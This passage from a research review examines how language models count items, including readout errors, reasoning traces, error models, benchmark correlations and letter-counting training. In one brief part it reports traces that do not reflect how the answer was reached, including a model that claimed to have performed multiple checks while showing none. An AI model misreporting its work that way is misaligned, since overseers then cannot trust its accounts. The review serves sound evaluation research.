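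In Qwen 2.5-32B, the change also broke 182 correct answers while fixing 84 wrong ones. The researchers then added the difference between the average vector for the true count and the average vector for the model's wrong answer. This corrected 28 to 43 percent of errors in the three models, but in Gemma it reduced accuracy from 100 to 35 percent on lists the model had previously counted correctly. These interventions seem to replace one preference with another rather than uncover a correct count, since uncovering one should have left most correct answers alone.

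The first change helped Qwen much more than Gemma, so Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that two models can make the same error for different reasons. That may be true, but Gemma's errors weren't the same as Qwen's, since Gemma also failed on most even lengths above 10. The researchers also predicted from the spread of Mistral Small's wrong answers that the change would do almost nothing for that model, but it corrected 28 percent of the errors.

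The best evidence for late readout failure therefore comes from Qwen 2.5, where the correct digit leads in the middle layers but the model then favours an even digit. Asking Qwen for the number of items plus one, as suggested for Model B, would be a simple further test of whether it has the exact count.

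## Counting by writing out the steps: what reasoning changes

Most of the errors described so far come from models that had to answer immediately, so a single position had to gather information about the whole list and produce the total. A model that writes a reasoning trace first can count in small steps. Suppose a passage mentions five cities and the model has already written "1. Seoul, 2. Beijing, 3. Lima". To continue, it only has to find the next city after Lima and write the number after 3. "Lima" and "3" are part of its input, so the model doesn't need to keep an exact running total in its vectors. At the end, it can reuse the last number it wrote as the total.

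Writing out the steps works well for counting letters in a word. When Xu and Ma had GPT-4o reason before answering, its accuracy at counting how often a letter appears rose from 82 percent to nearly 100 percent. Extra training worked less well. It raised Llama 3's accuracy on the same task from 35 to 70 percent, but lowered its accuracy at counting how many different letters a word has from 58 to 35 percent.

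### Building a total or reading one out

If a model already has the right count internally, as the studies of readout failures suggest, a trace might only help the model report it. Or the trace might produce a count that didn't exist before. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They showed seven open models a series of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. From many such trials, they estimated how much the letter at each position influenced the answer. A model that counts properly should give every position the same weight.

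Without reasoning, the models gave the correct answer too little probability to score even as well as an uninformed guess in most conditions, though the shortfall was slight, and the last few letters influenced their answers far more than those in the middle. With reasoning, the letters had nearly equal influence. Yet in the four models whose attention the researchers measured, the final answer drew mainly on the first and last of the original letters, with or without reasoning. The improvement must therefore come from the text the models wrote before answering. In the traces that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went through the letters again and wrote down intermediate counts, which the answer then drew on. The traces also grew much longer with more letters, but only somewhat longer when the two counts were close, as expected if the models were recounting everything.

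This favours the view that the model builds the total through the trace. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers closely examined only selected traces of 20 letters, and a model that had stored a count at the last letter would also attend strongly to that letter.

### Finding one record at a time

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens from Paul Graham's essays. Each passage contained 1 to 20 records, and each record was a sentence giving one city's score in an audit. The researchers made 12 comparisons between answering with and without reasoning. Ten used the same model in two modes, and the other two used separately trained versions.

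Reasoning raised average accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without it, even on the shortest passages, median accuracy fell from 100 percent for 3 records to 30 percent for 10 and zero for 20.

To find out why, Shan and colleagues examined attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. When these models answer immediately, some heads at the final position spread their attention over most of the records, which the researchers call *broad retrieval*. When the models reason, other heads attend mainly to the next record just before the model writes it down, which is called *targeted retrieval*. In one example, the next record received about 90 percent of the attention that a head gave to all ten records.

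The vectors also separate one running count from the next more clearly in the trace than in the passage. The researchers averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 10, then assigned each new vector to the count with the nearest average. In Qwen3-8B, this gave the right count for 46 percent of the records in the passage and 98 percent of the items in the trace. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

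The 98 percent figure overstates the result, however. It comes from traces chosen because they were correct, complete and numbered, so the vectors may partly reflect the number the model had just written. Across all usable traces, the figure was 59 percent. In a separate set of traces without numbers, it was 70 percent, which suggests that the model keeps track of its progress without written numbers, but less exactly than the 98 percent figure implies.

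Three interventions tested whether the models use these heads and vectors:

- Switching off the heads that find the next record raised the rate of wrong next items by 60 points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 for randomly chosen heads. There were only ten test cases per model.
- In traces without numbers, the researchers copied the vectors of one item over those of the item before it, for example the sixth over the fifth. The model then usually skipped the sixth record and wrote the seventh (24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma).
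- With the trace already written, erasing the vectors of the original records left accuracy at 97 percent in Qwen and 70 percent in Gemma. Erasing the trace instead lowered it to 1 and 15 percent.

The last result is good evidence that the model takes its final number from the trace rather than from the passage. The second result is harder to interpret because the copied vectors contain the city as well as the count. As Shan and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have continued from that city without using the count.

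They also trained two small transformers from scratch to count three target characters in scrambled Shakespeare. The one that learned to list each occurrence before answering reached 95 percent accuracy, while the one that answered directly stayed at 21 percent. The list had no numbers, so the benefit can't come only from reading off the last number.

### How errors add up in a trace

A trace replaces one hard step with many easy ones, and each of them can fail. If a model fails at any one record with probability γ, independently of the others, the formula for independent carry errors also gives its approximate chance of counting N records correctly:

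accuracy = (1 − γ)ᴺ

For 20 records, a failure rate of 1 percent per record gives an accuracy of 82 percent (0.99²⁰), and a failure rate of 5 percent gives 36 percent (0.95²⁰). The approximation 1 − Nγ gives 80 percent and zero, so it is useful only when Nγ is small.

The formula also predicts the size of the errors. If every failure is a missed record and γ is 1 percent, 91 percent of the wrong answers for 20 records would be exactly one too low. If γ is 5 percent, 59 percent would be, and most of the others would be two or three too low. Counting a record twice would make the answer too high. This process doesn't favour even numbers or any particular wrong answer, and in a complete trace you can find the record where the count went wrong. In a single pass, by contrast, models often give the same few wrong numbers for lists of many lengths.

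But a model that reasons can still make single-pass errors. In Ait Hou and colleagues' test, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on a reasoning model's output, had almost the same even–odd gap as Qwen 2.5-32B, which answers directly. If R1-Distill had counted every list item by item, the gap should have disappeared.

The formula fits Shan and colleagues' median accuracies well. When they left out one count at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. But γ isn't a measured rate of missed records, because they fitted it to final answers, and a good fit doesn't show that the failures are independent.

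Reasoning also works less well for long passages. Qwen3-32B's accuracy with reasoning averaged 98 percent for passages of up to 20,000 tokens but 73 percent when the researchers included lengths up to 100,000, a much larger drop than the failure rates on the shorter passages would have predicted. At 100,000 tokens, with only one record to find, the model was right in 14 of 30 cases with reasoning and 22 of 30 without. In 12 of its 16 failures with reasoning, it reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens, usually after repeating itself.

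### Identical items

Dai and Fan found no such benefit for long runs of one symbol. They compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking that the "off" setting stopped the reasoning. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Some pairs changed much more than the median. Capacity changed by between −3 and +7 items in half the pairs, but it rose by more than half in seven and fell by more than a third in two. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 12 items to at least 70. Gemma 4 26B fell from 83 to about 40 because it reached its output limit on nearly every longer list.

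Sixteen of the 77 models reached the output limit of 8,192 tokens before they had clearly lost count, which could have hidden a general benefit from reasoning, so Dai and Fan retested them with four times the limit. The median change over all 77 pairs rose only from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still gave no definite capacity, and eight of those used all 32,768 tokens on some lists of about 40 to 100 items, which they could have written out once in a few hundred tokens. A larger budget might therefore help particular models, but it wouldn't change the overall result much.

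Dai and Fan argue that a written total helps only if the model can match it to a place in the text. After writing "3. Lima", a model can find Lima in the passage and continue from there. After writing "37" for a list of a's, it can't find the 37th a, because all the a's are the same. It can copy the list with a number beside each item, but it then faces the original problem of knowing when to stop. As with the chains of links described earlier, the models they tested did much better when each step had its own words. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, followed a simple machine through up to 320 changes of state with 97 percent accuracy. Reasoning also made most models much better at tracking objects as they swapped places.

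The explanation fits both studies, but they differ in other ways. Shan and colleagues used at most 20 records, while the median model in Dai and Fan's study can count 50 identical items. Reasoning may have helped in Shan and colleagues' study mostly because the records were hard to find among thousands of other words, whereas counting a list of a's requires no searching. A more direct test would compare the same models, with reasoning on and off, on equally long lists of identical words and of different words.

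### Splitting a list into parts

If identical items are hard to count because they have no landmarks, adding landmarks should help. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Findings of the ACL), Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) put vertical bars into lists of one repeated word. The model counted the items between the bars, wrote down each partial count and added them up. For example, it might write "part 1: 7, part 2: 4, part 3: 8" and answer 19. The table shows the accuracy of three models with and without each half of the method.

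| List and answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 21–30 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, total only | 13% | 24% | 20% |
| Plain list, "step by step" | 11% | 26% | 60% |
| Split list, total only | 13% | 11% | 79% |
| Split list, partial counts written out | 61% | 86% | 91% |

Hasani and colleagues conclude that models need both the bars and the written counts. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o did need both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro improved a lot with either one alone. On split lists of 41 to 50 items, a version of Qwen trained for mathematics did better when it gave only the total (75 percent) than when it wrote out the parts (52 percent).

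Bars alone may make GPT-4o worse because a model's internal counter can restart when something interrupts the list, which leaves the model with several small counts and no total. On split lists of 11 to 30 items, 44 percent of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers equaled the size of the largest part, as did 13 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's. Some models therefore seem to report a partial count as the total.

When the models did write out the parts, most errors were in the partial counts rather than the final addition. GPT-4o's additions were all correct, while its partial counts were right 89 percent of the time. The per-step formula applies here too, with parts in place of records, so splitting a list of 100 items into five parts gives a model five chances to fail instead of 100. If each part failed 3 percent of the time, the total would be right 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵), which happens to be GPT-4o's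 score on the longest lists.

Hasani and colleagues also checked that Qwen2.5-7B uses the partial counts. They took two lists, one totaling 19 with a partial count of 4, and the other totaling 14 with a partial count of 6 in the same place. When they swapped the vectors for those two counts, the answers changed to 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds up the numbers in its trace.

The method is limited because somebody else has to put in the bars and know how many items the model can count reliably at once. A model that tries to group identical items itself has to count them first, and in Dai and Fan's traces a common mistake was getting the size of the last group wrong.

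### A correct spelling and a wrong total

A model sometimes spells a word correctly and then gives the wrong number of letters, as ChatGPT's voice mode did with "seventeen". Once a text model has written "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y", each letter is usually a separate token, so a wrong count after that can't be due to letters hidden inside tokens. The model may have failed to add up the r's, added them up without using the result, or settled on an answer before it started spelling. It may also have counted r's from elsewhere in the conversation, as happened in the long strawberry traces described earlier.

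Asking the model to write a running tally beside each letter would separate some of these possible causes. If the tally ends at three and the model still answers "two", the count was available in the text and the model went wrong afterwards. If the tally itself is wrong, it shows at which letter the error occurred. Neither result would show why the model answered "two" the first time, before it had spelled anything, because writing out the letters changes the task.

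### How far to trust the written steps

A reasoning trace can look like a calculation without being one. Dai and Fan collected 1,728 traces from their counting tests and used a language model to help classify all 697 that ended in a wrong answer or no answer. In 434 of those, or 62 percent, the visible reasoning didn't lead to the answer the model gave.

| Kind of failure | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model named a number before counting and then "confirmed" it, or showed no work | 104 |
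| The model counted its own copy of the list, which had drifted, run on too long or stopped at a round number | 247 |
| The model really counted but slipped, for example on the last group | 151 |
| The model kept rechecking until its output ran out, or its count never reached the reply | 195 |

The second group helps explain why some models tend to give round numbers for long lists. If a model writing out numbered a's no longer has a usable count of the original list, a round number seems a natural place to stop. In one trace, the model counted to 1,000 before it wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

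Correct answers can be just as poorly supported by the written trace. Of 80 correct answers for lists beyond a model's capacity, 30 came from traces with no item-by-item count. One model gave up its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count" and was right. A lucky guess is unlikely to be that precise, so the model may have used an internal estimate that never appeared in the trace. In another case, a model given 37 items wrote that it had performed multiple checks, but it showed no counting and wrongly answered 36.

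Some companies also show only a summary of the reasoning, so a step missing from the summary may have been in the original. Even a trace that contains every step may not be what produced the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. The answer did change in Shan and colleagues' passages and Hasani and colleagues' split lists. Nobody has yet run this test on traces in which models count long runs of a's, where the written steps and the final number often disagree.

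## What string tasks say about real capabilities

A miscount alone does not show that a model can't reason, that it will fail at some other task, or that other language models share the same internal fault. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, though people often infer them from a miscount.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its designers want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53 percent of the papers gave evidence for their benchmark's validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. About 41 percent of the benchmarks used constructed tasks and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world ones, so string tasks aren't unusual in being artificial.

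Whether a string task is a valid test depends on the claim it is used to support. Asking how many a's are in a list is a good test of whether a model can give that number, but a much weaker test of reasoning. The choice of questions also affects what a score shows. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The strawberry question has the opposite bias, since people shared it because models got it wrong.

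### Miscounts and reasoning

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Both proofs concern the permanent of a matrix, a close relative of the determinant, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly. The proofs, which the proof checker Lean verified, show that this is impossible for the permanent.

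Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, for an n × n matrix, Anthropic proved that the number of additions and multiplications grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI proved the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial.

Models that can do this can reason, in any ordinary sense of the word. But the proofs alone don't settle whether miscounts show a lack of reasoning, because the models that produced them may count perfectly well. A single model that does well at something hard and badly at counting is more useful evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes about half the time. In Dai and Fan's published comparison,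 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of nearly four hours, yet loses count of a's after 43 items.

A model writing a proof can work in many steps and correct mistakes that a checker such as Lean finds, while a model that has to state a count at once can do neither. A model that often miscounts could therefore be part of a system that proves theorems reliably.

Models that can count more items tend to be more capable in general, but there are large exceptions. Across 103 models, Dai and Fan found a correlation of 0.66 between counting capacity and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. Yet Claude Opus 4 can count three times as many items as GPT-5.4 (627 versus 208) and scores lower on the index (143.0 versus 156.5). For comparison, the much older GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6.

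### Skill in mathematics and code

Xu and Ma compared general models from six families with versions that developers had trained further on mathematics, formal proofs or code. Most had about 7 billion parameters. The mathematics and proof models were no better than the general ones at counting letters and similar tasks. This suggests that counting does not depend on general reasoning, which training in mathematics should improve.

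The code models did no better when they answered in words, but they succeeded when Xu and Ma asked for a Python program and ran it. To write a program such as "strawberry".count("r"), the model only has to copy the word, and the computer does the counting. The models could evidently write a correct procedure, but this didn't help them when they answered directly.

Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count the distinct letters in a word, which raised its accuracy on that task from 58 to 87 percent. But its accuracy at giving the length of a word fell from 75 to 39 percent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 79 to 73 percent. These skills seem to have been quite separate in small models from 2024. Current models get much more training in written reasoning, so the result may not hold for them.

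### Counting capacity and other benchmarks

A miscount could still predict failure on a particular task. Dai and Fan looked for such links by comparing models' counting capacity with their scores on 66 public benchmarks. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with counting capacity | Partial correlation, given general capability |
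|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.24 | Not given |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 0.31 | Not given |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.60 | Not given |
| METR time horizon | Completing long tasks | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning problems | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Balrog | Playing games | 0.87 | 0.07 |

Counting capacity correlates only weakly with performance on tests of expert knowledge and software repair. The higher correlations are harder to interpret, because better models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers statistically extract underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, the main "ability" is often a proxy for model size. Two tests can therefore correlate strongly without having anything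 specific in common.

A *partial correlation* corrects for this. It estimates whether, among models with similar general capability, those that count further also do better on the other test. Let x be counting capacity, y the benchmark score and z general capability. If r with two letters is the correlation between those two quantities, then

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

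The product r_xz × r_yz is the correlation to expect if general capability were the only link between the two tests. Dai and Fan used the Epoch index for z. Their published data for 24 models give rank correlations of about 0.829 between counting capacity and METR's time horizon, 0.655 between counting capacity and the index, and 0.904 between the time horizon and the index. The partial correlation is therefore

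(0.829 − 0.655 × 0.904) / √((1 − 0.655²)(1 − 0.904²)) ≈ 0.73

Dai and Fan report 0.74, using unrounded index scores. General capability explains nearly all of Balrog's link with counting, but much less of METR's. Dai and Fan also attribute the 0.60 for GPQA Diamond to general capability.

### How much to trust the link with long tasks

Dai and Fan found the METR result by screening 66 benchmarks, and that many comparisons are likely to produce a false alarm by chance. If no benchmark had any real link with counting and the comparisons were independent, each would still have a 5 percent chance of passing the usual threshold for significance, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁶).

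The *Bonferroni correction* allows for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real link. For METR it was 0.000049. Multiplying that by 66 gives about 0.003, which is still far below 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This doesn't rule out every other explanation. Eleven of the 24 models come from OpenAI and six from Anthropic, and models from the same company aren't really independent. Model size could also matter. Counting capacity correlates with total parameter count at 0.69, but companies haven't published parameter counts for most of the models in METR's data, so Dai and Fan couldn't correct for size.

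A real correlation does not guarantee better predictions. Dai and Fan tested this by predicting the time horizons of each company's models from the data on the other companies' models. The index alone gave an R² of 0.81, and adding counting capacity raised it to 0.90. But when they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the models, the estimated gain was 0.06, with a 95 percent interval from −0.24 to 0.30, so adding counting capacity could make the predictions clearly better or make them worse.

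Counting and other skills can also diverge widely across successive versions of a model. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600. Over the next two releases, counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 while scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. Between Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, counting capacity fell from 73 to 54 while the ARC-AGI-2 score more than quadrupled. Dai and Fan say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

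### Tracking objects

Dai and Fan suspect that counting and long tasks are linked because both require a running summary of everything so far, which no single part of the text contains. They tested this with a task that involves no counting. Four coloured objects start in four places, each instruction swaps the objects in two of those places, and the model has to say where one object ends up. A model's tracking capacity is the largest number of swaps at which it still usually answers correctly. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

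With reasoning off, tracking capacity had a correlation of 0.66 with counting capacity across 22 models. The partial correlation, given the Epoch index, was 0.65 in the 18 models that had an index score. These are seven of the models:

| Model, reasoning off | Counting capacity (items) | Tracking capacity (swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 580 | 131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 46 |
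| GPT-5.3 Codex | 210 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 30 | 48 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 | 4 |

Much of the correlation comes from differences between companies. Anthropic's models do well at both tasks, and without them the correlation falls to 0.31. Keeping all the models but subtracting each company's average from its models' results lowers it to 0.24. OpenAI's models tracked only four to seven swaps, although their counting capacities ranged from 25 to 210. Something in Anthropic's training may improve both skills without either depending on the other.

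Reasoning raised tracking capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, but the median factor for counting capacity was only 1.07. The written swaps give the model distinct points for keeping its place, which a list of a's lacks.

An experiment on Gemma 4 26B's internal vectors gives more direct evidence of a connection. Dai and Fan had already shown that when they copy in the vectors from the end of another list, the model sometimes continues from that list's count. They then took two histories with different first swaps but the same second swap, and copied only the vectors at the second swap from one history to the other. Gemma gave the object's location from the other history in 28 to 59 percent of answers, depending on the setup, compared with 13 to 39 percent after a control edit. It could still correctly report the first swap. The model may therefore store both counts and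 locations at the most recent positions, but the experiment covered only one model and histories of two swaps.

### The same error in other settings

Correlations between scores can't show whether the fault behind a miscount also affects other tasks. Garcia, who attributes miscounts to a poor connection between the internal count and the output head, looked for the same fault in broader tests. Garcia found no sign of it on GSM8K or on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On DROP, a reading test in which some questions require counting or arithmetic, Garcia found a limited effect of about 8 percentage points. Garcia tested small open models, but the results suggest that a model can have this fault without it affecting most of its answers.

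Ait Hou and colleagues tried a setting closer to ordinary software. When a language model uses another program as a tool, it has to supply that program's inputs, called arguments. The researchers gave two models the same lists as before, but asked how many arguments the model would pass to a tool. The even–odd gap was 90 points for Qwen 2.5-32B, compared with 88 for the original question, and 20 points for Gemma 2-27B, compared with 27. When the number of items was odd, both models still tended to answer with a nearby even number.

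The pilot used only 120 prompts, and the models stated a number instead of calling a tool. The pattern was also less stable in the warehouse paragraph described earlier. Gemma still had a 23-point gap there, but Qwen's shrank to 13 points because Qwen also got most of the even-length lists wrong.

Asking the models to list the items before giving the number made a much bigger difference. Qwen, Gemma and OLMo 2-32B then got at least 97 percent of both even and odd lengths right. The error might therefore appear often in an application that needs an immediate number, but never in one that lets the model write out the items first. To predict whether it will appear, researchers have to test the model the way people will use it.

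### From one model to another

Outside researchers can examine the internals of only those models whose weights are public, so most of the mechanisms in earlier sections come from models that are smaller or older than the best ones. Size alone can change the errors. Gemma 2-9B does better on odd lengths and Gemma 2-27B on even ones, although Llama 3.1-8B undercounts much as Llama 3.1-70B does. Models with similar errors can also respond differently to the same fix. For example, a change to a late layer helped Qwen much more than Gemma.

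Later training can also change a model's errors, as it changed the most common wrong answers of Qwen 2.5-32B and OLMo. A mechanism researchers find in one release may therefore be stronger, weaker or absent in the next, even if the two have nearly the same name.

Bracketed lists of random nouns are much rarer in ordinary text than the line breaks that Claude 3.5 Haiku handles well. A model may handle such lists with a procedure it learned for something else, and may count the items on an invoice with a different one.

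Comparisons of several models are a better basis for general claims. Dai and Fan examined six open models. A probe could read the count in all of them, but altering the running total changed the answer in only three. Other models of this kind probably also contain a readable count, but they may not use it in the same way.

### Training on the test

A test can also become uninformative once developers train models to pass it. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training in counting the r's in several thousand English words. They then tested it on 7,790 other words and repeated the experiment with the letters a and m. The table shows how often each version of the model failed.

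| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.62% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains and could then add them up in new words. That fits the large improvement on r, but it doesn't explain why the model also became much better at counting m's. If it had learned a general method for counting letters, it should have improved on a's too, but it hardly did. The model seems to have learned something broader than the number of r's in each token but narrower than a general method for counting letters.

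Someone who tested the r-trained model only on r's would conclude that it counts letters almost perfectly, even if the test used new words, as Conde and colleagues' did. New words guard against memorised answers, but a model can still score well because it has practised the same kind of question. To detect that, researchers also need to change the question, for instance by asking about another letter.

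Questions that closely resemble the strawberry question give weaker evidence of the same kind. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's account on X announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026), a user soon posted a reply in which ChatGPT found only one of the three r's in "cranberry", and the reporter's own attempt with GPT-5.5 gave two. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have fixed particular questions instead of letter counting in general, which is plausible, but two wrong answers aren't enough to establish it.

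In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a user added a fourth r to "strawberry" and three Gemini 2.0 models still answered "three". This looks like a memorised answer, but one model spelled the word normally in its reply, so it may have treated the extra r as a typo. Random strings avoid this ambiguity because they have no normal spelling.

### Giving the model a code tool

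A model that can run code needs different skills to pass a counting test. It has to decide to write a program, copy the string into it correctly and report the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors in the addition tests with code were failures of this kind. Testing a model with its tools makes sense for someone who just wants the right number, but the score then reveals little about how the model represents quantities.

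A model that uses code to count can still get the wrong answer if it has to type the list into the program. With a list of 1,000 a's, it could easily write too many or too few, since models also lose their place when they copy long runs. If the list is in a file, the program can read it directly, so the same model could answer the same question correctly.

### Why researchers still use short strings

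Despite these limits, string tasks avoid several problems that affect more realistic tests. A program can score every answer exactly, whereas 17 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on a language model to judge answers, and 13 percent used human ratings. Counting a's also requires almost no knowledge of the world, so a wrong answer has fewer possible causes. Bean and colleagues recommend separating the skill being tested from other demands, such as following a strict answer format, which is easier with a short string than with a complete office task.

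String tasks are also easy to vary. Xu and Ma asked the same letter-counting question in six wordings, and Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22 to 55 percent. A single wording would have made the measurement look more precise than it was. Writing six versions of a realistic task that takes several hours, and checking that they are equally hard, would be much more work.

Researchers can also generate new items whenever they suspect a model has seen the old ones. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some items back and mention generated tasks as a way to keep a benchmark up to date. They also recommend studying the errors, because models should fail a valid test for lacking the skill it measures. String tasks are well suited to studying errors because researchers can see exactly how far each answer is from the correct one.

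Simple tasks can help interpret success on harder ones. Dai and Fan built a series of small tasks with grids like those in ARC-AGI-2, such as counting cells or applying a stated rule. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 had higher ARC-AGI-2 scores than their counting capacities would predict, yet each failed at least one of these tasks with only four objects. The models may have adapted to the way ARC-AGI-2 presents its puzzles. Dai and Fan haven't tested this directly, but one could give the models the same small tasks in ARC-AGI-2's format and see whether the failures disappear.
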